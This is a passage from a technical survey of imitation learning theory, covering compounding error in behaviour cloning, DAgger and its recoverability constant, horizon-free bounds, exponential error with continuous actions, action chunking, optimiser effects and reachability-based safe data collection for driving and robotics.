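The factor T² falls to T without any interaction, because a vehicle can go over the edge only once. The argument from offline training is therefore partly right. Premise 5 is false as stated, but a weaker version is true: a learner that nearly always agrees with the expert stays in the expert's states in nearly all runs. The bound also holds whatever the clone does half a metre from the centre, since it already counts every such excursion as a crash.

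If an expert goes over the edge once in 10,000 drives and the clone has an error rate of 0.001, the bound allows the clone an accident in 10.01% of drives, about a thousand times the expert's rate. For the bound to guarantee no more than one added accident in 10,000 drives, the clone's error rate would have to be one in a million. The simplest way to check this is to count the expert drives on which the clone would have disagreed with the expert at least once. To be 95% confident that the share of such drives is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 fresh drives without a single disagreement. If experts make those drives just for the test, they will have three accidents on average.

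The bound also has conditions, some of which are easy to overlook:

- The clone must start where the expert started and drive the same vehicle on the same roads. Pomerleau's network that relied on the ditch failed on the way back, and no error rate from the outward journey would have revealed this.
- The error rate must come from fresh drives, not from the training pairs.
- Actions must be discrete, and the expert must always choose the same one in the same situation. Otherwise harmless variation counts as disagreement.
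- Runs must have a known length. At 1,000 steps Tε is already 1, and the bound permits an accident on every drive.

The inequality holds even if the clone cannot observe everything that the expert did. For example, if the expert brakes at the sound of a horn and the recordings contain only camera images, the clone will disagree with the expert more often, so ε will be higher.

For accidents, DAgger's advantage depends on how often the expert could recover from a wrong action. The constant u is now the most by which one wrong action can raise the probability of an accident, so it is at most 1. On a stretch where a single wrong turn is certain to cause an accident, u is 1 and DAgger's main term is Tε, no better than the offline bound. If the expert could prevent an accident after 99 wrong turns out of 100, u is 0.01 and the main term drops to 0.001. The constant left over in DAgger's guarantee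 matters more here because a probability can't exceed 1, so that constant alone could make the bound too large to be useful, and the engineer would have to run more rounds to shrink it. With enough rounds, DAgger's guarantee improves when the expert can usually recover, while the offline bound does not, because nothing in the recordings ensures that a clone will make the expert's corrections.

### States missing from the recordings

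All these bounds start from a given error rate. How low that rate can go depends on the recordings, and Rajaraman and colleagues asked what the best possible algorithm could do with them. Their setting is a task with S distinct states, T steps and N recorded runs. The rewards are hidden from the learner, and its shortfall is the reward it loses compared with the expert. They prove that for every learning algorithm there is some task on which the expected shortfall is at least of order

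$$\frac{S\,T^2}{N}$$

In a state that no recording contains, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where its own actions lead, so it can only guess. In the worst tasks, the chance of being in such a state at any given step is of order S/N. This can happen at any of T steps, and a wrong guess can spoil up to T steps, which gives the two factors of T.

When the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, plain behaviour cloning also achieves this rate, so no other offline method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The limit also applies to a learner that may act for N runs and ask the expert about every state it reaches, so DAgger has no advantage over cloning on the worst tasks. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because on those tasks the learner can't undo a wrong guess and u is of order T.

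If the only loss is an accident, a wrong guess adds at most 1 to the total loss, so one factor of T drops out of the bound. Cloning's extra risk is then at most of order ST/N, which means that a drive twice as long needs twice as many recordings for the same guarantee.

Knowing how the world responds to actions helps. Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, for a learner that knows exactly where each action leads. The learner copies the expert in states that appear in the recordings. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that bring its overall distribution of states close to the expert's. Such a learner could work out that turning left from half a metre right of centre leads back to familiar road, even though nobody demonstrated that turn. For a consistent expert, this lowers the rate to ST^{3/2}/N, an improvement by a factor of 10 for 100 steps if the constants are equal. Knowledge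 this accurate is available for some robots, but it is hard to get for a van on gravel.

### Three regimes of difficulty

These are worst cases, and practitioners often find that cloning works well. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, explain the difference by sorting tasks by whether the learner's policy class contains the expert and whether the expert visits the states the learner will visit.

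In the easy regime, some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert exactly. With enough recordings, ε and T²ε then both go to zero, so the engineer needs only more data and a larger network.

In the hard regime, no setting of the weights reproduces the expert, so some error remains however much data there is. Those errors lead to some states the expert never visits. Spencer and colleagues hold that, without further access to the expert, the learner will then unavoidably do worse than the expert by an amount of order T²ε. The clone beside the drop is in this regime if its network can't quite represent the expert's steering.

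In the middle regime, which they call "Goldilocks", the learner still can't represent the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. They use the density ratio, which is how many times more often the learner is in a state than the expert is. If the ratio never exceeds C, the extra cost of cloning is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. Suppose the expert is half a metre off centre at one step in 1,000 and the clone at one in 100, and the ratio is no higher in any other state. Then C is 10, and with u = 1 and ε = 0.001 the limit on the steps outside the lane falls from 10 to 1. If the expert never leaves the centre but the clone does, C is infinite.

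Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE for this middle regime. The simplest version runs the learner in a simulator to see which states it visits, then retrains it on the original recordings, with more weight on the states it visits more often than the expert did. If the estimated weights are accurate, the factor C disappears from the bound. The expert doesn't have to return, but the learner does have to act, so the method is offline only with respect to the expert and needs a good simulator. The method also can't give weight to a state that has no recording. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that their claim that most real tasks lie in the middle regime is speculation.

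Their example of how one error leads to more is a car approaching a yellow light. The learner receives its own previous action as an input, a common design because it makes driving smoother. Suppose that in a recording of 100 steps the expert drives on for 60 and then brakes for 40. A policy that repeats the previous action differs from the expert at only one recorded step, the one where braking begins, but when it drives the car itself it never brakes. Here Tε is 1, so the accident bound correctly gives no guarantee of safety.

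In 2019, De Haan and colleagues described such failures as a confusion about causes, in which the learner mistakes a symptom of the expert's decision for its reason. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in the 2019 experiments could observe every relevant variable, so no hidden cause could have confused it. They attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable policy class, made worse by distribution shift. The dispute is partly over words, but it affects the remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, better coverage of the states would be enough, and no experiment would be needed to find out what caused the expert's actions.

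### Why common benchmarks hide the problem

Spencer and colleagues also tested plain cloning on seven standard simulated control tasks, using 25 expert runs per task and averaging scores over seven random seeds. On CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, the clone matched the expert's perfect score of 500. On the HalfCheetah runner, it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. It scored about 3% below the expert on the two-legged Walker2d and 8% below on the one-legged Hopper. The clone's average was much lower than the expert's only on the four-legged Ant, at 3,353 against 4,186, where both scores varied widely.

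Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks lie in the easy regime. The expert is usually a neural network already trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner is another network that receives the same information about the simulated robot's state, so it can represent the expert almost exactly. A human driver, by contrast, uses memory, hearing and knowledge of the road that the recordings lack. Some papers had reported poor results for cloning on such benchmarks, but cloning did reasonably well when Spencer and colleagues repeated those experiments with better optimisation and different networks. As a result, they could not show that ALICE improves on cloning, since there was hardly anything to improve.

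Average scores may hide safety problems. On Walker2d the clone's mean score was close to the expert's, but its spread was 634 points, compared with 89 for the expert. A few early falls among many good runs could explain the difference, though the scores alone don't establish this. Spencer and colleagues recommend measuring how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself reaches. They recommend doing this on tasks where the learner's policy class deliberately differs from the expert's. This would measure the drift directly, but it would not count accidents.

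### Cloning without the penalty for length

For more than a decade, the usual summary of this theory was that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows with the square of the horizon in offline imitation, but only in proportion to the horizon in interactive imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this difference came from the method of analysis. The paper studies ordinary behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which maximises the log-likelihood of the recordings. Its analysis does not require the expert to be optimal. It assumes that the policy class contains the expert, which puts the task in Spencer's easy regime, but it allows for a limited number of recordings.

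The main idea is to count whole runs instead of steps. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 10% of the expert's drives. The chance that 50 recorded drives all fail to expose it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, whether each drive has 100 steps or 1,000. The older analysis estimated the error per step and multiplied it by T, the number of steps, as though every wrong step fell in a different run, but errors often cluster in the same run. Suppose a clone misreads a kind of junction that occurs in 1% of 100-step drives, and steers wrongly for ten steps there. Its error rate per step is 0.001, which multiplied by 100 gives 10%, but it disagrees with the expert in only 1% of drives.

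For the general result, Foster and colleagues compare the probability distributions of whole runs under the learner and under the expert. They measure the difference by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\int\left(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\right)^2$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no run in common. Let the class contain K candidate policies, let n be the number of recorded runs, and let the total reward of a run lie between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, training brings the distance down to 2 ln(K/δ)/n or less. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most 4R times the distance. Together these give

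$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\,\ln(K/\delta)}{n}$$

where J now stands for expected reward. T does not appear, although it can still enter through R or K:

| Total reward of a run | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and R | R ln K / n | T R ln K₁ / n |
| Up to 1 per step, so R = T | T ln K / n | T² ln K₁ / n |

The table leaves out constants, and K₁ is the largest number of candidates for any one step. Sharing parameters matters because the network can use what it learns about a bend at step 3 again at step 80. With a separate policy for each step, the learner must learn T independent policies from the recordings. The worst case of Rajaraman and colleagues uses separate policies, so their quadratic limit doesn't contradict the linear rate in the middle column. Foster and colleagues also prove that interactive learning can't improve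 on cloning's rates without further assumptions about the policy class, even where mistakes are easy to correct.

For accidents, R is 1, so the clone's extra accident probability is at most 8 ln(K/δ)/n for drives of any length, provided the recorded drives are as long as those in deployment. This bound supports offline imitation much more strongly than Tε does.

The proviso matters because n is the number of runs, and longer runs contain more data. An engineer with 5,000 recorded steps could have 50 drives of 100 steps or five of 1,000, and the guarantee for the longer drives is ten times weaker. So for a fixed amount of recorded driving, the risk limit does grow in proportion to the length of the drive.

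The limit is also very loose. With only 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, holding the extra accident probability to 1% requires about 7,900 recorded drives. A small network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, for which the same formula gives about 89 million drives. Real networks generalise far better than this count implies, so the theorem is more useful for showing how risk changes with the length of a run than for estimating how large the risk is.

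Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and on the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 300, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. They scaled the reward so that a perfect run was worth the same at any length, then measured how far the clone's reward fell short of the expert's for different numbers of recorded runs. The shortfall did not depend on length on Walker2d and was slightly smaller for longer runs on BeamRider. Both results agree with the theory, but Walker2d is one of the benchmarks on which Spencer and colleagues had already found cloning easy. The experiments confirm what happens when the theory's assumptions hold and are weak evidence about tasks where those assumptions fail. Foster and colleagues also did not measure how often the clone fell.

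### When the learner cannot represent the expert

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the policy class contains the expert, and Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of what happens without it outside their scope. They expect interactive learning to have advantages in practice, and suggest that these come from what the learner can represent and from exploration, not from the horizon itself.

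*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies the case where no policy in the learner's class matches the expert. In this case, behaviour cloning's errors again compound quadratically, and the paper uses interactive methods to avoid this. Because expert recordings are often scarce in such tasks, it also uses other offline data to reduce the interaction required. Finally, it uses simulated control tasks to examine which states the learner's practice runs should start from.

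The bound Tε on accidents still holds when the learner can't represent the expert, because it doesn't assume that the learner can. But ε can't fall below the error rate of the best available network. If that network disagrees with the driver once in 1,000 steps, the bound for a 100-step drive stays at about 10% whether the engineer has 50 recordings or 50 million. More data helps only if it lets the engineer use a better network or shows the expert recovering from the positions that the errors lead to.

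The analysis also assumes discrete actions, but many machines have continuous ones. A clone that outputs a steering angle never matches the expert's angle exactly, so if every mismatch counts as an error, it errs at every step and Tε equals T. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) accepts that errors appear to compound less with discrete actions, but argues that results like those of Foster and colleagues suit continuous control badly because they require a closer estimate of the expert than training can deliver. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the horizon.

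## Why continuous control is harder

Bounds that count mismatches are useless for steering angles and motor torques, because a clone almost never reproduces the expert's number exactly, however many recordings it learns from. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie (2025) consider an expert whose action varies gradually with a single number between 0 and 1. From n perfectly accurate recordings, a learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, or 0.001 for 1,000 recordings, yet the expected share of mismatches stays at 100%. The bound of Foster and colleagues fails for the same reason. The clone's runs almost never match the expert's exactly, so the Hellinger distance stays at its maximum of 2, and the bound allows a loss of 8R even though the total reward is at most R.

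An engineer could round every angle to the nearest degree, which would make exact matches possible again. But rounding changes the wheel's angle by up to half a degree at each step, and the bound would still have to include the effect of those errors.

A useful bound therefore has to depend on the size of the errors. Suppose that changing one action by one unit, with the clone choosing all later actions, changes the cost of the rest of the run by at most L. The clone's extra cost is then at most L times the total size of its errors over an expert run. L resembles the recoverability constant, except that the recoverability constant assumes the expert takes over after the wrong action. L is therefore small only if the clone can cope with being slightly off course.

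### Stability

Suppose a vehicle imitates an expert whose path runs one metre from a drop. If a 1 mm deviation towards the drop grows by 10% a step, it takes the vehicle over the edge at step 73 and would reach 1.1¹⁰⁰ mm, or about 14 metres, after 100 steps. If deviations shrink by 10% a step instead, even a fresh 1 mm error at every step never adds up to more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 mm, so the vehicle stays well clear of the edge.

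Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of disturbances die away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict version, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It compares two runs of the same system, one with states s and actions a, the other with states s′ and actions a′, and requires that

$$\|s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\|\le c\rho^{t}\|s_1-s'_1\|+\sum_{i=1}^{t}c\rho^{\,t-i}\|a_i-a'_i\|$$

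for some constants c ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. The first term limits what remains of a difference in starting positions, and the sum limits what remains of every later difference in the actions. With c = 1, ρ = 0.9 and actions that differ by at most 1 mm, the sum never exceeds 10 mm.

A system is open-loop stable if it meets this condition when the actions follow a fixed script. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if it meets the condition when that policy chooses actions in response to the state. A broomstick on someone's palm can be closed-loop stable while the person keeps balancing it. A car with its steering wheel locked is not open-loop stable, because a slight turn carries it further and further from its lane. A robot arm that receives position commands is often open-loop stable, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position.

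If the clone and the system are stable together, L is at most c(2 + ℓ)/(1 − ρ), however long the run is, where ℓ is the most the clone's action can change per unit change in the state. With c = 1, ρ = 0.9 and ℓ = 1, that limit is 30. But recordings can show that the expert keeps the system stable without showing whether the clone will.

### Exponential error in a stable system

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns policies they call simple. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness around that average has the same distribution in every state. A standard neural network that outputs one steering angle usually comes close to fitting this description.

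They construct a family of tasks in which every system is open-loop stable and also stable under its own expert. From n recorded runs, a learner can bring its total error on the expert's runs down to some small amount ε_n. But for any training method that produces simple policies, the family contains a task on which the extra cost in execution is at least of order

$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{M\ell^2}\right\}$$

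where M measures how sharply the policy's response may bend. The second term is a ceiling that stops the growth, and it is lower for policies with sharper responses.

The exponential growth is modest over short runs. The quadratic bound for discrete actions, restated in terms of total error, multiplies that error by T, the number of steps. Leaving constants aside, the exponential factor at 100 steps is 131, similar to the discrete bound's 100. At 200 steps the factors are about 17,000 and 200. A companion theorem shows that the probability of large errors doesn't vanish as the number of recordings increases, so these errors are not confined to rare runs.

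The theorem makes no assumption about how the learner uses the recordings, so it covers inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, and even offline reinforcement learning where the learner knows the costs.

### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof uses a pair of systems that produce the same recordings but need different corrections. In both systems, x is the sideways distance from the expert's line and y is a second coordinate. Each system adds the expert's action to the movement that would occur without it. The table uses 0.2 for the construction's free parameter.

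| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x without any action | 1.2x + 0.3y | −0.95x + 0.3y |
| Next y without any action | −0.3x + 0.6y | 0.6y |
| Expert's action on x | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's action on y | 0.3x | 0 |
| Next x and y with the expert | 0 and 0.6y | 0 and 0.6y |

Both systems are stable without any action, and each is stable under its own expert. If every recording starts on the line, x is always 0. Both experts then apply −0.3y to x and nothing to y, so the recordings are identical.

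A clone that copies the recordings applies kx − 0.3y to x, but the recordings contain no information about k. Off the line, each step multiplies x by 1.2 + k in system 1 and by k − 0.95 in system 2. Deviations shrink in system 1 only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system 2 only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5% a step in either system, which turns 1 mm into about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

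Doing nothing is safe in both systems, while copying the expert is not. In system 1, a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back. The expert's −0.3y cancels this pull, which does no harm because the expert also corrects x directly. The clone copies the cancellation but not the correction, which never appears in its training data.

Something must still push the clone off the line, so in the full proof half the runs start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a curved function that no learner can recover exactly from n recordings. The clone's small error there moves it sideways at the first step. The expert makes no such error, so no recording shows how to correct it. The learner could instead not copy the expert on the line, but then it incurs error from that mismatch.

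All this depends on the learner having no model of how the system responds to its actions. Given that the system is system 1, the learner could rule out every k outside the safe range.

### Systems that only the expert keeps stable

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that may be stable only while the expert controls them. The factor becomes 2^T for every non-interactive method, including those that produce abrupt policies, random policies or policies with memory. It passes 1,000 after 10 steps and a million after 20, and the growth stops only when the cost reaches its maximum.

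The theorem applies only when the state has enough dimensions, and the minimum rises with the length of the run. For 100 steps, it is 43. The simulated humanoid in the DART experiments had a 376-dimensional state, but the state of the vehicle beside the drop has only two dimensions, so the theorem doesn't apply to that vehicle.

These are worst-case results, and they don't show that ordinary robots behave like the systems in the proofs. But they do show that when actions are continuous, a safe expert doesn't guarantee a safe cloned policy without further assumptions about the system, the policy or the data.

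### Policies that hedge

For stable systems, the construction fails if the policy is allowed to violate any one of the three requirements for being simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single coordinate, x. Each step multiplies x by a fixed factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and adds the policy's action. The learner doesn't know which factor applies. A policy that tracks the time step can apply −1.1x at odd steps and 1.1x at even ones. If the first guess is wrong, a 1 mm deviation grows to 2.2 mm, and the next action brings it to zero.

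A policy without a clock can instead toss a coin at each step, which gives it an even chance of cancelling the deviation each time. After 10 steps, it has failed to cancel the deviation in only one in 1,024 runs on average, but in that run the deviation has reached 2.7 metres. The average deviation across all runs still grows by 10% a step, because it keeps growing in the increasingly rare runs where it hasn't been cancelled. This may be good enough for a high success rate, but it offers little reassurance where a single large deviation is an accident.

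Diffusion policies, which are popular in robotics, can hedge similarly. Such a policy starts from random noise and removes it in stages until an action remains. It can represent several quite different actions for the same state, and its randomness can vary from state to state. Researchers usually use diffusion policies because human experts do a task in several ways. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that they may also help imitate an expert who does it only one way.

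In a simulation of the system from the proof, ordinary behaviour cloning suffered severe compounding error. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in blocks of four or eight did better still. Purely random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy, because the system is stable by itself and those errors did not accumulate. Since the system was designed to be hard, the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but gives little evidence of how often real tasks work this way.

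### Recordings with enough spread

Better data is the other way to avoid this problem. If the expert's recordings had included even slightly different values of x, the learner could have determined whether k was −1.2 or 0.95. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out in every direction and the expert keeps the system stable. The performance gap between the clone and the expert then grows only in proportion to T, even if the system is unstable without the expert. The result also requires that the policies be smooth and that the clone's error on the recordings be small.

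A careful expert rarely provides such spread unprompted. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a follow-up that Simchowitz and Pfrommer co-wrote, obtains it by adding random noise to the actions the machine executes while recording the expert's intended actions as labels. DART also adds noise, but adapts it to the learner's errors. In the follow-up, the noise has a fixed size and the expert needs only one session, so collecting the data doesn't require running the learner or measuring its errors.

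This works because the noise passes through the same system as the clone's errors. If a small sideways push grows quickly, the noise spreads the recordings widely in that direction, so the learner gets the most examples where its errors would grow fastest. The recordings cover little in directions where disturbances fade, but the clone's errors fade there too. Some recordings must stay free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the path the clone should follow. In simulation, with enough noise, this method matched more elaborate interactive methods on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than DAgger or DART on Humanoid.

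When the system is unstable, recordings of an undisturbed expert can't rule out exponential error. The engineer therefore has to choose between a less predictable clone and a riskier recording session, as with DART.

### Executing several actions before looking again

Action chunking requires no new data. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the machine executes several of them before the policy receives another observation. The chunking paper proves that this can prevent exponential error in an open-loop stable system. Between observations, the policy cannot react wrongly to its own deviation, and the system's natural stability shrinks that deviation.

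Suppose, roughly, that deviations shrink by 10% a step during a chunk and that the clone's misguided reaction at the start of the chunk can at worst triple their effect. After 10 steps the deviation may still have grown, by a factor of 3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.05. After 11 steps the factor is 0.94, so deviations shrink from chunk to chunk. If the reaction could multiply their effect by six, chunks would need 18 steps. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the possible overreaction. For chunks longer than the threshold, the theorem limits the total squared deviation to a constant times the squared error on the expert's runs, regardless of the horizon.

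For chunking to help, the machine must execute each predicted chunk of actions without using new observations, not just predict it. In a test on Tool Hang, a simulated precision task for a robot arm, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate, even though the policy received the full state of the simulation. The paper warns that the method is "not a silver bullet", because errors in an open-loop unstable system grow when they aren't corrected.

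### A different explanation for chunking

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) question whether compounding error is the main reason that chunking helps in practice. They suggest that chunking instead compensates for a policy's limited memory. For example, a human expert may pause for a second before gripping an object, but a policy that sees only two camera frames can't tell how long it has already paused. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may pause forever. Executing a long chunk of actions carries it through the pause.

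To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot executed as a chunk before taking a new observation. The four simulated tasks were screwing a leg into a table, pushing a T-shaped block, fitting a gear and doing kitchen jobs. With human demonstrations, success was highest for chunks of intermediate length. With an automated expert whose actions depended only on information available to the policy, success was highest when the robot took a new observation after every action. When the researchers added hidden behaviors to the automated expert for the table task, such as waiting up to 16 steps or repeating an alignment, intermediate chunks became best again.

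They also tried to reduce compounding error directly on the furniture task. With 100 demonstrations from the automated expert without hidden habits, executing four actions at a time worked best, so compounding error seemed to matter. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, more data favoured shorter chunks only slightly. Three rounds of HG-DAgger with 40 corrections each also had little effect on the best chunk length, and they could detect no effect when the expert had hidden habits.

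Giving the policy more memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden habits, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-frame policy, which executed six, reached 90.6%. The study also includes two delicate tasks on real robots, with 20 trials for each setting:

| Frames seen | Pill task: 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | Bag task: 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
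|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The pill task was to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, and the bag task was to slide a paper slip into a tight plastic bag. The pattern supports the memory explanation, but the best results improved only slightly. The best eight-frame policy succeeded in three more trials than the best two-frame policy on the pill task and one more on the bag task.

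This evidence doesn't refute the theory of compounding error. All the policies in the study were diffusion policies, which the theorem about simple policies doesn't cover, so the experiments can't show what a simple policy would have needed. The experiments also conflict with the earlier result on Tool Hang, where chunks helped even though the expert's actions depended only on the visible state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier test used too few demonstrations, or that removing the expert's failed runs, about 30% of the total, changed the behaviour left to copy. Both explanations are plausible but not established. For now, it seems that compounding error matters most when data are scarce, and that memory probably matters more once there are a few hundred demonstrations.

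The answer affects safety because some robots execute chunks lasting half a second to a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 14 metres in that time. If long chunks mainly make up for poor memory, an engineer can improve the memory and let the machine react sooner.

### Lower loss, worse execution

In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, the clone's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its deviation when executed rose. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (Zhang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen and attributes part of it to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

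In their simplest model, the held-out loss weights each error in the clone's response by how much the expert's states vary in that direction. In execution, the weight depends on how much the clone's own states vary. Suppose clone A's response is wrong by 0.5 per unit of deviation, but only in a direction where the expert's states vary by 0.01. Clone B's is wrong by 0.05 in a direction where they vary by 1. The squared errors are 0.000025 for A and 0.0025 for B, so A looks a hundred times better on the recordings. If A's error then lets deviations in its direction grow until they also vary by 1, its squared error in execution is 0.25, a hundred times worse than B's.

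Common optimisers such as Adam and Muon speed up training by rescaling each update using statistics of the gradient. But training can still be slow in directions where a layer's inputs hardly vary, and those may be the directions in which errors grow. DoPr first rescales the update by the variation in each layer's inputs, to make learning more even across directions, and then applies the usual optimiser.

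On the simulated humanoid, adding DoPr to each of four optimisers raised the reward without consistently lowering the training or held-out loss. On Tool Hang and Transport, two robomimic tasks learned from camera images, it raised the success rate while the training loss was equal or worse. There is less evidence in robots for the stronger effect, where an optimiser reduces held-out loss but performance falls, because the clearest case comes from fine-tuning a language model on mathematics.

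For the robomimic tasks, Zhang and colleagues report the best success rate that any saved version of the policy reached during training. They could find that rate only by running the policies. An engineer who chose by held-out loss alone could pick clone A.

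## When leaving the expert's states becomes an accident

A clone that drives ten centimetres to the right of the expert's line has made an error, but whether it matters depends on how close the car is to the edge of the road. The bound of Tε on added accidents is calculated as if every disagreement with the expert were a crash, so it holds on any road but greatly overestimates the accidents on most of them. To predict accidents, an engineer also needs to know where the danger is, which recordings of good driving don't show.

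Engineers usually define an accident by naming the states that count as failure. On the road beside the drop, this failure set L contains every position beyond the edge. A function l(x) gives the distance from state x to L, and it is zero or negative inside L. A run violates the safety constraint if it enters L, whereas a deviation is any difference from what the expert would have done. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) objects that SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger define safety by deviation, which is not the same as staying out of a failure set.

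Suppose one clone drives 1.5 metres to the left of the expert on a wide, empty road, and another drives 12 centimetres to the right on a narrow stretch where the expert passes 10 centimetres from the edge. Only the second clone has an accident, even though its deviation is less than a tenth as large.

### States with no way back

Distance alone doesn't settle the matter either, because a vehicle can still be on the road when an accident has become unavoidable. Let y be its distance from the edge and v its sideways speed towards the edge, and suppose that the driver can reduce that speed by at most a = 2 metres per second every second. The vehicle then moves another v²/(2a) towards the edge before the drift stops, so the closest it comes is

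$$V = y-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

When the vehicle is 80 centimetres from the edge and drifting towards it at 2 metres per second, V is −0.2 metres. The recorded cost is still zero, but no driver could prevent the fall.

Control engineers call the set of such states the backward reachable tube. For a general system, V is the smallest value that l takes over the rest of the run when the controller acts as well as possible. The tube is the set of states where V ≤ 0. Ciftci and colleagues add a disturbance d, which stands for the errors that a clone might make and which always acts as badly as possible within a limit d̄:

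$$V(x)=\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\, l(x_t)$$

Here u is the control and x_t the state at time t in a run that starts from x. If errors can cancel up to 60% of the steering in the road example, only 0.8 of the 2 metres per second per second remains, and the tube grows:

| Drift towards the edge | Room needed without errors | Room needed with errors of up to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 6 cm | 16 cm |
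| 1 m/s | 25 cm | 63 cm |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 2.5 m |

V rarely has such a simple formula in real systems. A program can compute it by covering the state space with a grid and working backwards from the failure set. At each grid point, it takes the smaller of two numbers: the current distance to failure, and the value of the next state when the controller makes its best choice against the worst disturbance. It repeats this until the values stop changing. With 101 grid points per state variable, three variables give about a million points, which is manageable, but six give about a trillion. For larger systems, engineers train a neural network to approximate V.

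The tube is based on the best possible recovery, but a clone that never learned to steer back can crash from many states outside it, including a slow drift that any human driver would correct without thinking.

Careful experts slow down early and keep well away from the edge, so V stays high throughout their recordings and the learner never sees how they would escape from a state where V is nearly zero. This gap is larger for more careful experts. Recording more drives by the same expert does little to fill it, because the expert avoids the same places each time.

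### Steering the expert towards the danger

SAFE-GIL fills the gap by pushing the expert towards failure during recording. Like DART, it disturbs the expert's actions, but it uses V to choose the direction. At each step the program draws a limit d̄ at random between 0 and a maximum d̄_max. It then finds the disturbance d* within that limit that lowers V fastest, and the robot carries out

$$\pi^G(x)=\pi^*(x)+d^*(x;\bar d)$$

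where π*(x) is the expert's own action. As in DART, the program stores that action as the label, so the recordings come to include the expert's steering away from the drop. Ordinary behaviour cloning on them completes the method.

The limit is random because a full-strength push at every step could take the expert too close to failure. It also gives the recordings a range of error sizes, which they should have because nobody knows in advance how large the clone's errors will be.

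Ciftci and colleagues first tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It moved at one metre per second and could turn by up to about 57 degrees per second. The expert was a planning program that minimised a combination of distance to the goal, penetration of obstacles and control effort. They trained each imitator with 10 random seeds and ran it from 100 random starting states. SAFE-GIL's policies collided much less often than ordinary clones, especially when there were few demonstrations. Some dangerous states never appeared in the undisturbed recordings, even as the number of demonstrations grew.

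A second simulated task used an aircraft that had to taxi 200 metres without straying more than 10 metres from the centre of the runway. The expert knew the aircraft's position, but the learner saw only images from a camera on the wing. In both tasks, a larger permitted disturbance made the finished policy safer and its safe runs more costly:

| Task | Largest disturbance, as a share of full control | Share of runs that failed | Cost of the safe runs |
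|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.2 | 0.19 | 2975 |
| Navigation | 0.4 | 0.11 | 3089 |
| Navigation | 0.6 | 0.07 | 3156 |
| Taxiing | 0.1 | 0.66 | 9.5 |
| Taxiing | 0.3 | 0.63 | 12.6 |
| Taxiing | 0.5 | 0.11 | 14.1 |

For taxiing, the cost is the mean squared distance from the centre line. In navigation, the collision rate fell by almost two thirds while the cost rose by 6%. The 6% may overstate the decline in performance, because the cost covers only runs without a collision. These make up 93% of runs at the highest setting and 81% at the lowest, and the additional runs probably include some that pass close to obstacles and would have a high cost for any driver.

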